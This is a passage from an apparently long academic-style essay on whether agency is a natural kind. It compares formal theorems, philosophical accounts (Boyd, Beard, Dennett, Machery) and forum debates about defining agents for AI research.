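Nayebi also proves that if two systems do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither remembers distinctions that the tests do not require, they must remember the same distinctions. Different tests can require different memories, so the result does not identify one internal structure that all agents share.

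### A shared vocabulary

In 2022 Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed that psychology, artificial intelligence, economics, control theory and neuroscience already share a "common model" of the intelligent decision maker. In this model, a decision maker exchanges inputs and outputs with its world, has a goal, and contains components for perception, choosing actions, evaluating how well things are going, and predicting the world. Sutton argued that the disciplines use different names for essentially the same ideas and would benefit from neutral terms.

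Neutral terms would make the accounts easier to compare but would not make them agree. An engineer and a psychologist could both describe a thermostat's switching rule as its component for choosing actions and still disagree about whether something with no component for prediction is an agent. Sutton's list describes what decision makers have in common, so it depends on some agreement about which things are decision makers.

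Researchers can share the word "model" without noticing that they apply it to different things. Under Conant and Ashby's definition, a heater stuck on one setting can be a model of the weather. Richens and colleagues don't accept such a heater as evidence of a model, because a constant rule need not predict anything. Baltieri and colleagues found that the control theorists' sense is a special case of a broader Bayesian one. In each case, people had used the same word for decades before they discovered the difference by comparing exact definitions.

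### Comparison with the proofs of the 1930s

Church, Kleene and Turing proved that their definitions of computability cover the same functions. Most theorems about agency prove that one definition implies another but not the reverse, and they start from different assumptions.

| Result | Strength | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| McGregor and colleagues on unique optimality | same extension | any policy |
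| Biehl and Virgo | reading | any machine with known workings |
| Complete class theorems | implication, with a near converse for finitely many states | losses and a list of states |
| Baltieri and colleagues | implication | a controller that has reached its target |
| Richens and colleagues | implication | a system that achieves many goals |
| Richens and Everitt | implication, with a partial converse | a system that decides well in many environments |
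| Nayebi | implication | a system that does well on average at a set of tests |

The results that start from any policy or machine apply to so many systems that they hardly separate agents from anything else. The results with substantial conclusions start from a system that someone has already described as pursuing goals well. They establish what capable agents must be like, but cannot be used to decide which systems are agents.

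The theorems are also hard to combine, because one theorem's conclusion rarely supplies another's premise. Richens and Everitt, for example, consider decisions that have no effect on the environment, while the internal model principle is about controllers whose purpose is to affect it. In the 1930s, by contrast, proving a new definition of computability equivalent to any established one was enough to show that it was equivalent to all of them.

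## Immature theory or no natural kind

The accounts of agency may disagree because the theory is still immature, or because agents do not form a natural kind. A natural kind is a category that reflects a real grouping in the world, so findings about some members generalise to others. Gold is the usual example. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample can expect every other pure sample to melt at the same temperature. The category "things that weigh less than a kilogram" also has an exact boundary, but a chemist who studied one of its members would learn almost nothing about the rest.

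### Strict kinds and clusters

On the strict view, all members of a natural kind, and nothing else, share some property that explains their other common features. Every gold atom has 79 protons, and this explains how gold melts, conducts and reacts. SJ Beard, in *Agency is not a natural kind*, allows a slightly wider test, in which a kind needs either a clear boundary or a clear property that everything has to some extent, as everyday objects have mass. Beard thinks agency has neither a clear boundary nor such a property.

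Biological species fail the strict test, since no single trait belongs to all dogs and only to dogs. The philosopher Richard Boyd therefore proposed that some natural kinds are clusters of properties that a common cause holds together. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) summarises the idea in three conditions:

- the properties tend to occur together;
- causal mechanisms keep them together;
- the boundary may be fuzzy, and members may have the properties in different ways or to different degrees.

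Dogs resemble one another because they share ancestors and interbreed. A dog born with three legs is still a dog. The boundary between species can be vague, as when neighbouring populations in a ring interbreed but the two at its ends do not.

A cluster supports generalisation even though it has exceptions. Suppose that, of 100 systems, 50 can plan and 50 can learn from mistakes. If the two abilities were unrelated, about 25 systems would have both. If 45 have both, the chance that a system can learn rises from 50% to 90% once we know it can plan. But Boyd requires more than a correlation. If all 100 systems are animals, the cause may lie in how nervous systems evolved, which gives no reason to expect that a machine with the ability to plan can also learn. For example, a chess program can search many moves ahead without ever learning from a defeat.

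Chai and Railton come close to treating agency as a cluster. They list seven capacities: representing the surroundings, having goals, estimating the value of possible actions, deciding, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. They call the seven a "functional kind" because together they allow a system to pursue a goal over time in varied circumstances. As a cause, they suggest that early organisms had to find what they needed to survive and reproduce, and that even a little agency would have helped. They accept a sponge larva as an agent with a low profile, since it swims towards light and finds a place to settle on a reef, whereas a grain of sand could drift along the same path without being an agent.

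A functional kind supports fewer generalisations than a species does. Hearts and bicycle pumps both move fluids, but dissecting a heart will not show what a bicycle pump is made of. Generalisations about a functional kind have to follow from the function itself. For example, Richens and colleagues proved that any system that reliably achieves many long goals must contain a model of its world, whatever its parts are. For sufficiently capable systems, their theorem therefore connects two of the seven capacities that evolution connects in animals.

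### The argument from disagreement

The case against agency as a natural kind has two premises:

1. If agency were a natural kind, good definitions that researchers reached independently would agree on which systems are agents.
2. The good, independent definitions of agency do not agree on this.

If both are true, agency is not a natural kind.

The history of the thermometer casts doubt on the first premise. Makers marked mercury and alcohol thermometers with 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at its boiling point, but the two disagree in between. The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang reproduces nineteenth-century figures in which alcohol reads about 44 when mercury reads 50. Temperature is still a real quantity. The thermometers disagree because the two liquids expand differently as they warm, and physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that could correct for this. Logicians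 similarly had to go beyond primitive recursion before their definitions of computability agreed.

Limiting the first premise to mature definitions would make the second premise harder to support. Kenton and colleagues published the causal definition in 2022, and the paper on maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) followed in 2024. But the cyberneticists' definition of purposeful behaviour dates from 1943, so not every account can be called immature because it is new.

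The first premise is also too strict for natural kinds that are clusters of properties. Defining a species by interbreeding doesn't work for bacteria, which do not mate, but defining it by ancestry does. Boyd still counts species as natural kinds. If agency is a cluster, good definitions need to agree only about its central members, and we should expect them to disagree about borderline cases such as thermostats.

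Some definitions of agency appear to disagree only because they answer different questions. Adlam and colleagues require an agent to model the world and compare its options because they want to understand the agency people show when they deliberate. They point out that philosophical accounts of free will and moral responsibility usually presuppose this ability. They also mention the biologist Michael Levin's argument that even memories can be agents. The two claims don't conflict, because they use the word "agent" for different purposes.

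*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) distinguishes several such questions. Philosophers ask which movements count as intentional actions. Other researchers study "epistemic agency", meaning how someone gathers and uses knowledge, or ask how a company can act as a single agent. In law, an agent is someone who acts on another's behalf, so an estate agent is an agent because of an agreement with a client. *Meta-theory of rationality*, a series of essays by the AI researcher Cole Wyeth, also separates questions within the formal theory. It asks whether a theory useful for building agents should also be useful for describing them, or for becoming a better agent.

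Separating the questions does not remove every conflict. Observers who agree on a system's boundary and goal can still disagree about which changes it must adapt to, or about whether a controller that looks up its answers in a table is an agent.

Defenders of a natural kind can reply that the criteria agree on clear cases. At least once they exclude trivial goals, they all count a person as an agent but not a falling stone. This is weak evidence, because researchers test their proposals on such cases and discard the proposals that fail. By contrast, the definitions of computability agreed about infinitely many functions that nobody had used to design them. A comparable test for agency would use an unfamiliar machine. Language models are the nearest thing to one, and the accounts disagree about whether they are agents.

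The accounts are also less independent than Church's and Turing's were. MEG and the method of Orseau and colleagues both formalise Dennett's intentional stance, and two people who worked on MEG also worked on the causal definition. Agreement between these accounts would therefore be weaker evidence than the agreement between Church's and Turing's in 1936. The overlap also makes it harder to explain their disagreement by different starting points.

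### The case for an immature theory

*Agent foundations* (Altair, August 2025) gives a reason to expect better definitions. Agency, like computation, does not depend on the material a system is made of, so Altair expects mathematics to reveal the nature of agency without experiments on any particular material. Researchers are still unsure which mathematical objects to study, so on this view it is no surprise that their definitions disagree.

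Altair does not think mathematics can start from nothing. Archimedes probably could not have worked out the theory of computation, because nothing in his experience would have suggested a computing machine. Charles Babbage designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, and his contemporaries could have worked out the theory without knowing anything about transistors. Altair believes people today have similarly rich experience of agents but lack understanding of what they already know.

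An anonymous commenter replying to Altair suggests that computation may be a one-off, an intuitive idea that happened to have a simple mathematical form. People remember such successes and forget the elegant theories that never matched anything. Gödel's view that computability was exceptional even within logic supports this objection, as does the fact that definitions of randomness agree only in part.

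Another commenter, aysja, defends reasoning from first principles by pointing to Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Turing machines. Aysja adds that most experiments also lead nowhere, so a high failure rate is not a particular weakness of theory. The anonymous critic answers that experiments later tested the successful theories and corrected or eliminated the flawed ones. Altair agrees that a finished theory must be tested against reality, but after more than three years of work does not yet have a theory that makes strong claims.

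Mateusz Bagiński suggests that the theory of agents might instead resemble the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some results but must observe or simulate much of the behaviour. Under Kleiber's law, for example, an animal's energy use grows roughly as the ¾ power of its mass, so an animal 10,000 times as heavy as another uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Biologists found this pattern in measurements, so Geoffrey West and colleagues knew what to explain when they later derived it from the networks that carry resources around the body. Bagiński leaves open which comparison is right, and adds that the theory we need might group things differently from the ordinary idea of agency, so that we would no longer treat agency as one thing. In that case the present theory would be immature, and agency would still not be a natural kind.

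Altair also wrote that Turing studied computation to build better computers. The commenter gjm has the impression that Turing's practical work on machines instead grew out of the theory. Another commenter, dsj, recalls that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure logic, Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical test could identify the provable formulas. The historical record supports the commenters, and Altair was not very confident in the claim.

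Hilbert's question showed what a definition of computation had to achieve, but theorists of agency have no single problem to guide their definitions. Someone who wants to know whether a machine will resist being switched off may need a different definition from someone who wants to know whether a cell pursues food.

Nate Showell compares the research to string theory, which critics fault for studying something that experiments cannot reach, and asks for testable predictions about current systems. In response, Wyeth cites an earlier prediction that language models would be fairly good at predicting sequences drawn from a universal prior without further training, and apparently they are. This is evidence for a theory of ideal learning, but it does not help to define an agent, because a system can predict well without pursuing a goal.

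The discussion also returns to an old exchange about how planets move. One group insists on simple mathematics and proposes circular orbits, while the other expects no simple rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors find the laws of planetary motion. The AI researcher Richard Ngo once objected that planets are unusually easy to describe mathematically, and that people who study happiness or successful companies do better by observation. He has since moved much closer to the opposing view and now thinks we should treat even sociology much more like physics.

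Carleton University's *Common Agent Theory* (2026) expresses a more modest hope, that a common theory will develop from many researchers' contributions, as in other sciences. Sciences do improve this way, but sometimes they improve by abandoning a category.

### The comparison with life

In *We are confused about agency* (February 2026), Cole Wyeth questions the title's claim, a popular slogan among researchers who study agency for AI safety. Wyeth gives a probability of about 65% that "confused" is the wrong word, and compares agency with life. Biology has many general principles, including evolution, inheritance through DNA and thermodynamic limits, but living things use a wide variety of mechanisms. Agents may likewise solve common problems in similar ways even if no single theory covers them all.

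In the discussion, Wyeth describes agents as an "empirical cluster" of things that share properties such as learning and planning towards narrow targets. Wyeth expects no sharp definition and does not think AI safety needs one, but was willing to judge a list of test cases:

| System | Wyeth's verdict |
|---|---|
| Thermostat | a very weak agent, or not one |
| Rocket with active steering | agent |
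| Nematode worm | agent |
| Ant swarm | agent |
| Amazon, the company | agent |
| The United Kingdom | sometimes useful to treat as one |
| Humanity over the last thousand years | almost never useful to treat as one |
| Evolution by natural selection | not an agent |

Some of these verdicts are about the system, and others are about whether the description is useful. The last verdict conflicts with the view of a co-author of the causal definition, who treated a human reflex as a decision made by evolution.

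A critic replied that the slogan means something more specific than Wyeth supposed. In the critic's view, the anomalies and limitations of expected utility theory suggest that a much better theory remains to be found. The critic compared this to physics before Einstein, when physicists made accurate predictions with equations about space and time but still had to rethink both. Wyeth answered that physics is unusual in replacing one elegant theory with another, and that different theories may suit different aspects of limited agents.

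Another commenter argued that a theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of unlimited ones as the limits are removed, just as relativity gives Newton's results at low speeds. Wyeth accepted this as a condition on any clean theory of limited agents, but replied that it does not show that such a theory exists. Wyeth is right, though the condition can still help in the search for one.

The comparison with life can also support the immaturity view. One critic noted that biology had an extensive literature before Darwin and before genetics, although it lacked ideas that now seem basic. After Linnaeus classified living things, a biologist might have thought that the main confusion was over. Even in 1900, nobody knew about the networks of genes that switch one another on and off. Wyeth, who doesn't claim to know the history well, suspects that our understanding of agency is more formal,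 complete and unified than biology was in 1800. But a biologist in 1800 could not have listed the missing ideas, so a field's present state is a poor guide to how much it lacks.

Biologists have not agreed on a definition of life. NASA has used the definition "a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution". Mules are a standard counterexample, because they are alive but almost always sterile. Defenders can reply that the definition is meant for populations, but then it can't be used to decide whether a single animal is alive.

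The philosopher Carol Cleland and the astronomer Christopher Chyba argued in 2002 that disputes over how to define life are premature. Before chemists had a theory of molecules, people could define water only by features such as being clear and dissolving many things. Other liquids share those features, and muddy water is not clear. Chemists could identify water as H₂O only once they had a theory of what substances are made of. Cleland and Chyba therefore recommend looking for a general theory of living systems before trying to define life. A major obstacle is that all known life on Earth appears to have a common ancestor, so biologists have in effect studied only one example.

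Researchers who study agency have more variety, because they can compare animals with machines and companies. But people design machines and companies, often to do what people do. Features that all three share may therefore reflect the designers rather than the nature of agency.

The philosopher Edouard Machery argued in 2012 that scientists should give up defining life. He thought attempts to define the everyday concept would probably fail, because psychologists have found that people do not generally sort things by applying definitions. Scientists could try to define a scientific concept instead, but evolutionary biologists, molecular biologists and researchers who simulate life on computers will each prefer a definition that suits their own work, and there will be no way to choose among them.

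Both parts of Machery's argument carry over to agency. Ordinary speakers disagree about whether thermostats are agents, and economists, biologists and control engineers use the word for different purposes. The second part is less secure because sciences can merge. In the first half of the twentieth century, biologists combined genetics with Darwin's theory, although many had thought the two conflicted. The theorems that connect the accounts of agency could be early steps towards a similar merger, but so far they are too weak and too hard to combine.

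Cleland, Chyba and Machery disagree about whether scientists will ever be able to define life, but all three think they should stop arguing about a definition now. Biologists discovered the structure of DNA without a definition of life. Richens and colleagues likewise proved their theorem about world models by stating what a system can do, without first defining an agent.

### Several kinds of agency

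The word "agent" might cover several natural kinds, as "jade" does. In the nineteenth century, mineralogists found that jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different compositions. If agency is like jade, the definitions disagree because each describes a different kind.

Overlapping definitions can also remain in use together. Brønsted and Lowry defined an acid as a substance that gives up a proton, and Lewis defined it as one that accepts a pair of electrons. Boron trifluoride contains no hydrogen, so it has no proton to give up and is an acid only in Lewis's sense. Chemists choose the definition that suits the reaction, and they understand why the two definitions classify some substances differently.

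The same system can be described in several ways. *A phylogeny of agents* considers an ant colony, which adapts when its food is moved and finds a way around obstacles. Most definitions would count the colony as some kind of agent, but an economist might describe it as a market in which individual ants respond to prices. *Decomposing agency* finds the informal concept of agency useful even though it has no accepted formal definition, and treats humans as the central case, with cats and countries as further examples.

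Foster defends agency as a way of organising computer science. Operating systems organise computation around the process, a running program with its own memory. In Foster's terms, a process executes a program, while an agent pursues a goal. The concept of an agent would be used alongside that of a process, just as the database transaction did not replace the file. Foster's main distinction is between systems that follow a policy fixed in advance and systems that work out a course of action when given a goal. This excludes a thermostat, and even a spacecraft that flies for years on plans with built-in alternatives. The proposal does not require agency to be a natural kind, since files are not one either and are still a very useful category for engineers.

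Recent work on biology and society also divides the concept:

- *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes several measures of agency and warns against combining them into one score. It presents them as an answer to DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), who worry that biological agency lacks a proper research programme. An agent in this sense must renew the conditions for its own operation. A language model could be part of a larger physical organisation that does so, but the whole organisation would then be the agent. A group needs evidence of agency beyond that of its members.
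- Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, reject the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual. If they are right, a test that examines a system in isolation will miss part of what it is meant to find.
- *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) replaces a single scale with three dimensions. It draws on philosophical work that ranges from Elizabeth Anscombe on intention to Michael Bratman on shared action.

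Pluralism is too easy to defend if anyone can answer a disagreement by announcing another kind. Splitting jade into two minerals was a discovery because each mineral has many properties of its own. A pluralist about agency should likewise show that each proposed kind supports generalisations beyond its definition. Linear regulators meet this standard because, by the internal model principle, any linear regulator that robustly cancels a disturbance contains a copy of the process that generates it. Self-maintaining systems may meet it too, but a category such as "systems that people find it useful to call agents" probably does not.

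### Agency as a summary of other facts

Beard's own argument draws on Derek Parfit's account of personal identity and does not depend on disagreement between definitions. Parfit held that being the same person as before consists only in connections such as memory and character, which can hold to a greater or lesser degree. Beard thinks agency works the same way. Once we know how a system makes decisions and acts on them, there is nothing more to discover about whether it is "really" an agent. The word "agent" summarises those facts well when applied to people but may mislead us when applied to machines.

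Beard's practical worry is that treating agents as a natural kind introduces an ideal without our noticing. If a real agent maximises utility, then people, animals and current machines seem to be unfinished versions of one. Describing AI systems as single-minded pursuers of goals might also help to make them so, because developers train them partly on what people write about them. By contrast, when the physicist Leo Szilard reportedly told workers on the atomic bomb project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that is trying to kick them, the advice made them careful but had no effect on the uranium.

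One commenter objects that doubts about utility maximisation are not doubts about agency, since many accounts of agency do not use it. The commenter also asks which notion of a natural kind Beard has in mind. On a lenient view associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, a category is a natural kind if it is useful in science, and by that standard agency qualifies as well as many biological categories do. Beard concedes that our interests partly determine which boundaries we consider clear. This weakens the conclusion, because species and many other respectable categories would depend on our interests too.

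Another commenter argues that evolution makes agency a natural concept, at least for organisms that can sense, move and handle things. Beard replies that evolution often settles for good-enough solutions, so organisms may never pursue goals perfectly. This is a good reply to the view that all agents share an essence, but not to the view that agents form a cluster, because members of a cluster can have the shared properties imperfectly.

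Dennett's position lies between Beard's and the strict view. For Dennett, how well a description in terms of goals predicts a system is an objective matter, like the temperature of soup. Where to start using the word "agent" is more like deciding whether the soup is hot, which depends partly on who is eating it.

### What each view predicts

The views differ in what they lead us to expect from future research.

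| View | What we should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Immature theory of one kind | new, independent definitions increasingly agree, even about unfamiliar systems | definitions of the same thing that stay apart after long study |
| Cluster | the capacities occur together in new types of system, for a reason we can identify | systems in which the capacities vary independently |
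| Several kinds | each definition supports generalisations of its own | one definition that explains everything the others do |
| Dennett's real patterns | goals predict behaviour cheaply, and rival interpretations can do equally well | evidence that settles which of two equally predictive interpretations is right |
| Summary of other facts | knowing that something is an agent adds nothing once we know how it decides | laws about agents that hold across very different mechanisms and that the mechanisms alone do not reveal |

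The immaturity view is the hardest to refute, because its supporters can always ask for more time. It would be easier to refute if they said in advance which definitions should converge. Some definitions have already converged somewhat, since the proposal to measure MEG under interventions and the voting simulation of Jørgensen and colleagues both combine prediction by goals with the causal account. But researchers who knew both accounts designed these combinations, so they do not show independent agreement.

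A fairer test would fix several definitions, along with their boundaries, goals and cut-offs, before applying them to machines that the definitions' inventors had not considered. Agreement far more often than chance would support a single kind or a cluster. If the definitions disagreed, researchers could check the pluralists' expectation that each one would still predict something else about the machines, such as how they behave after their task changes.

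Current AI systems already cast doubt on the cluster view. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of these systems' goals, while the systems form their own plans and intermediate goals. Animals that plan usually have goals of their own, because they have to feed themselves and avoid danger. A machine can plan well without ever having had to do either, so the cause that makes these capacities occur together in animals need not do so in machines. Developers might still combine the capacities, since a machine that sets its own intermediate goals needs less supervision. The cluster would then have a commercial cause in machines and an evolutionary one in animals.
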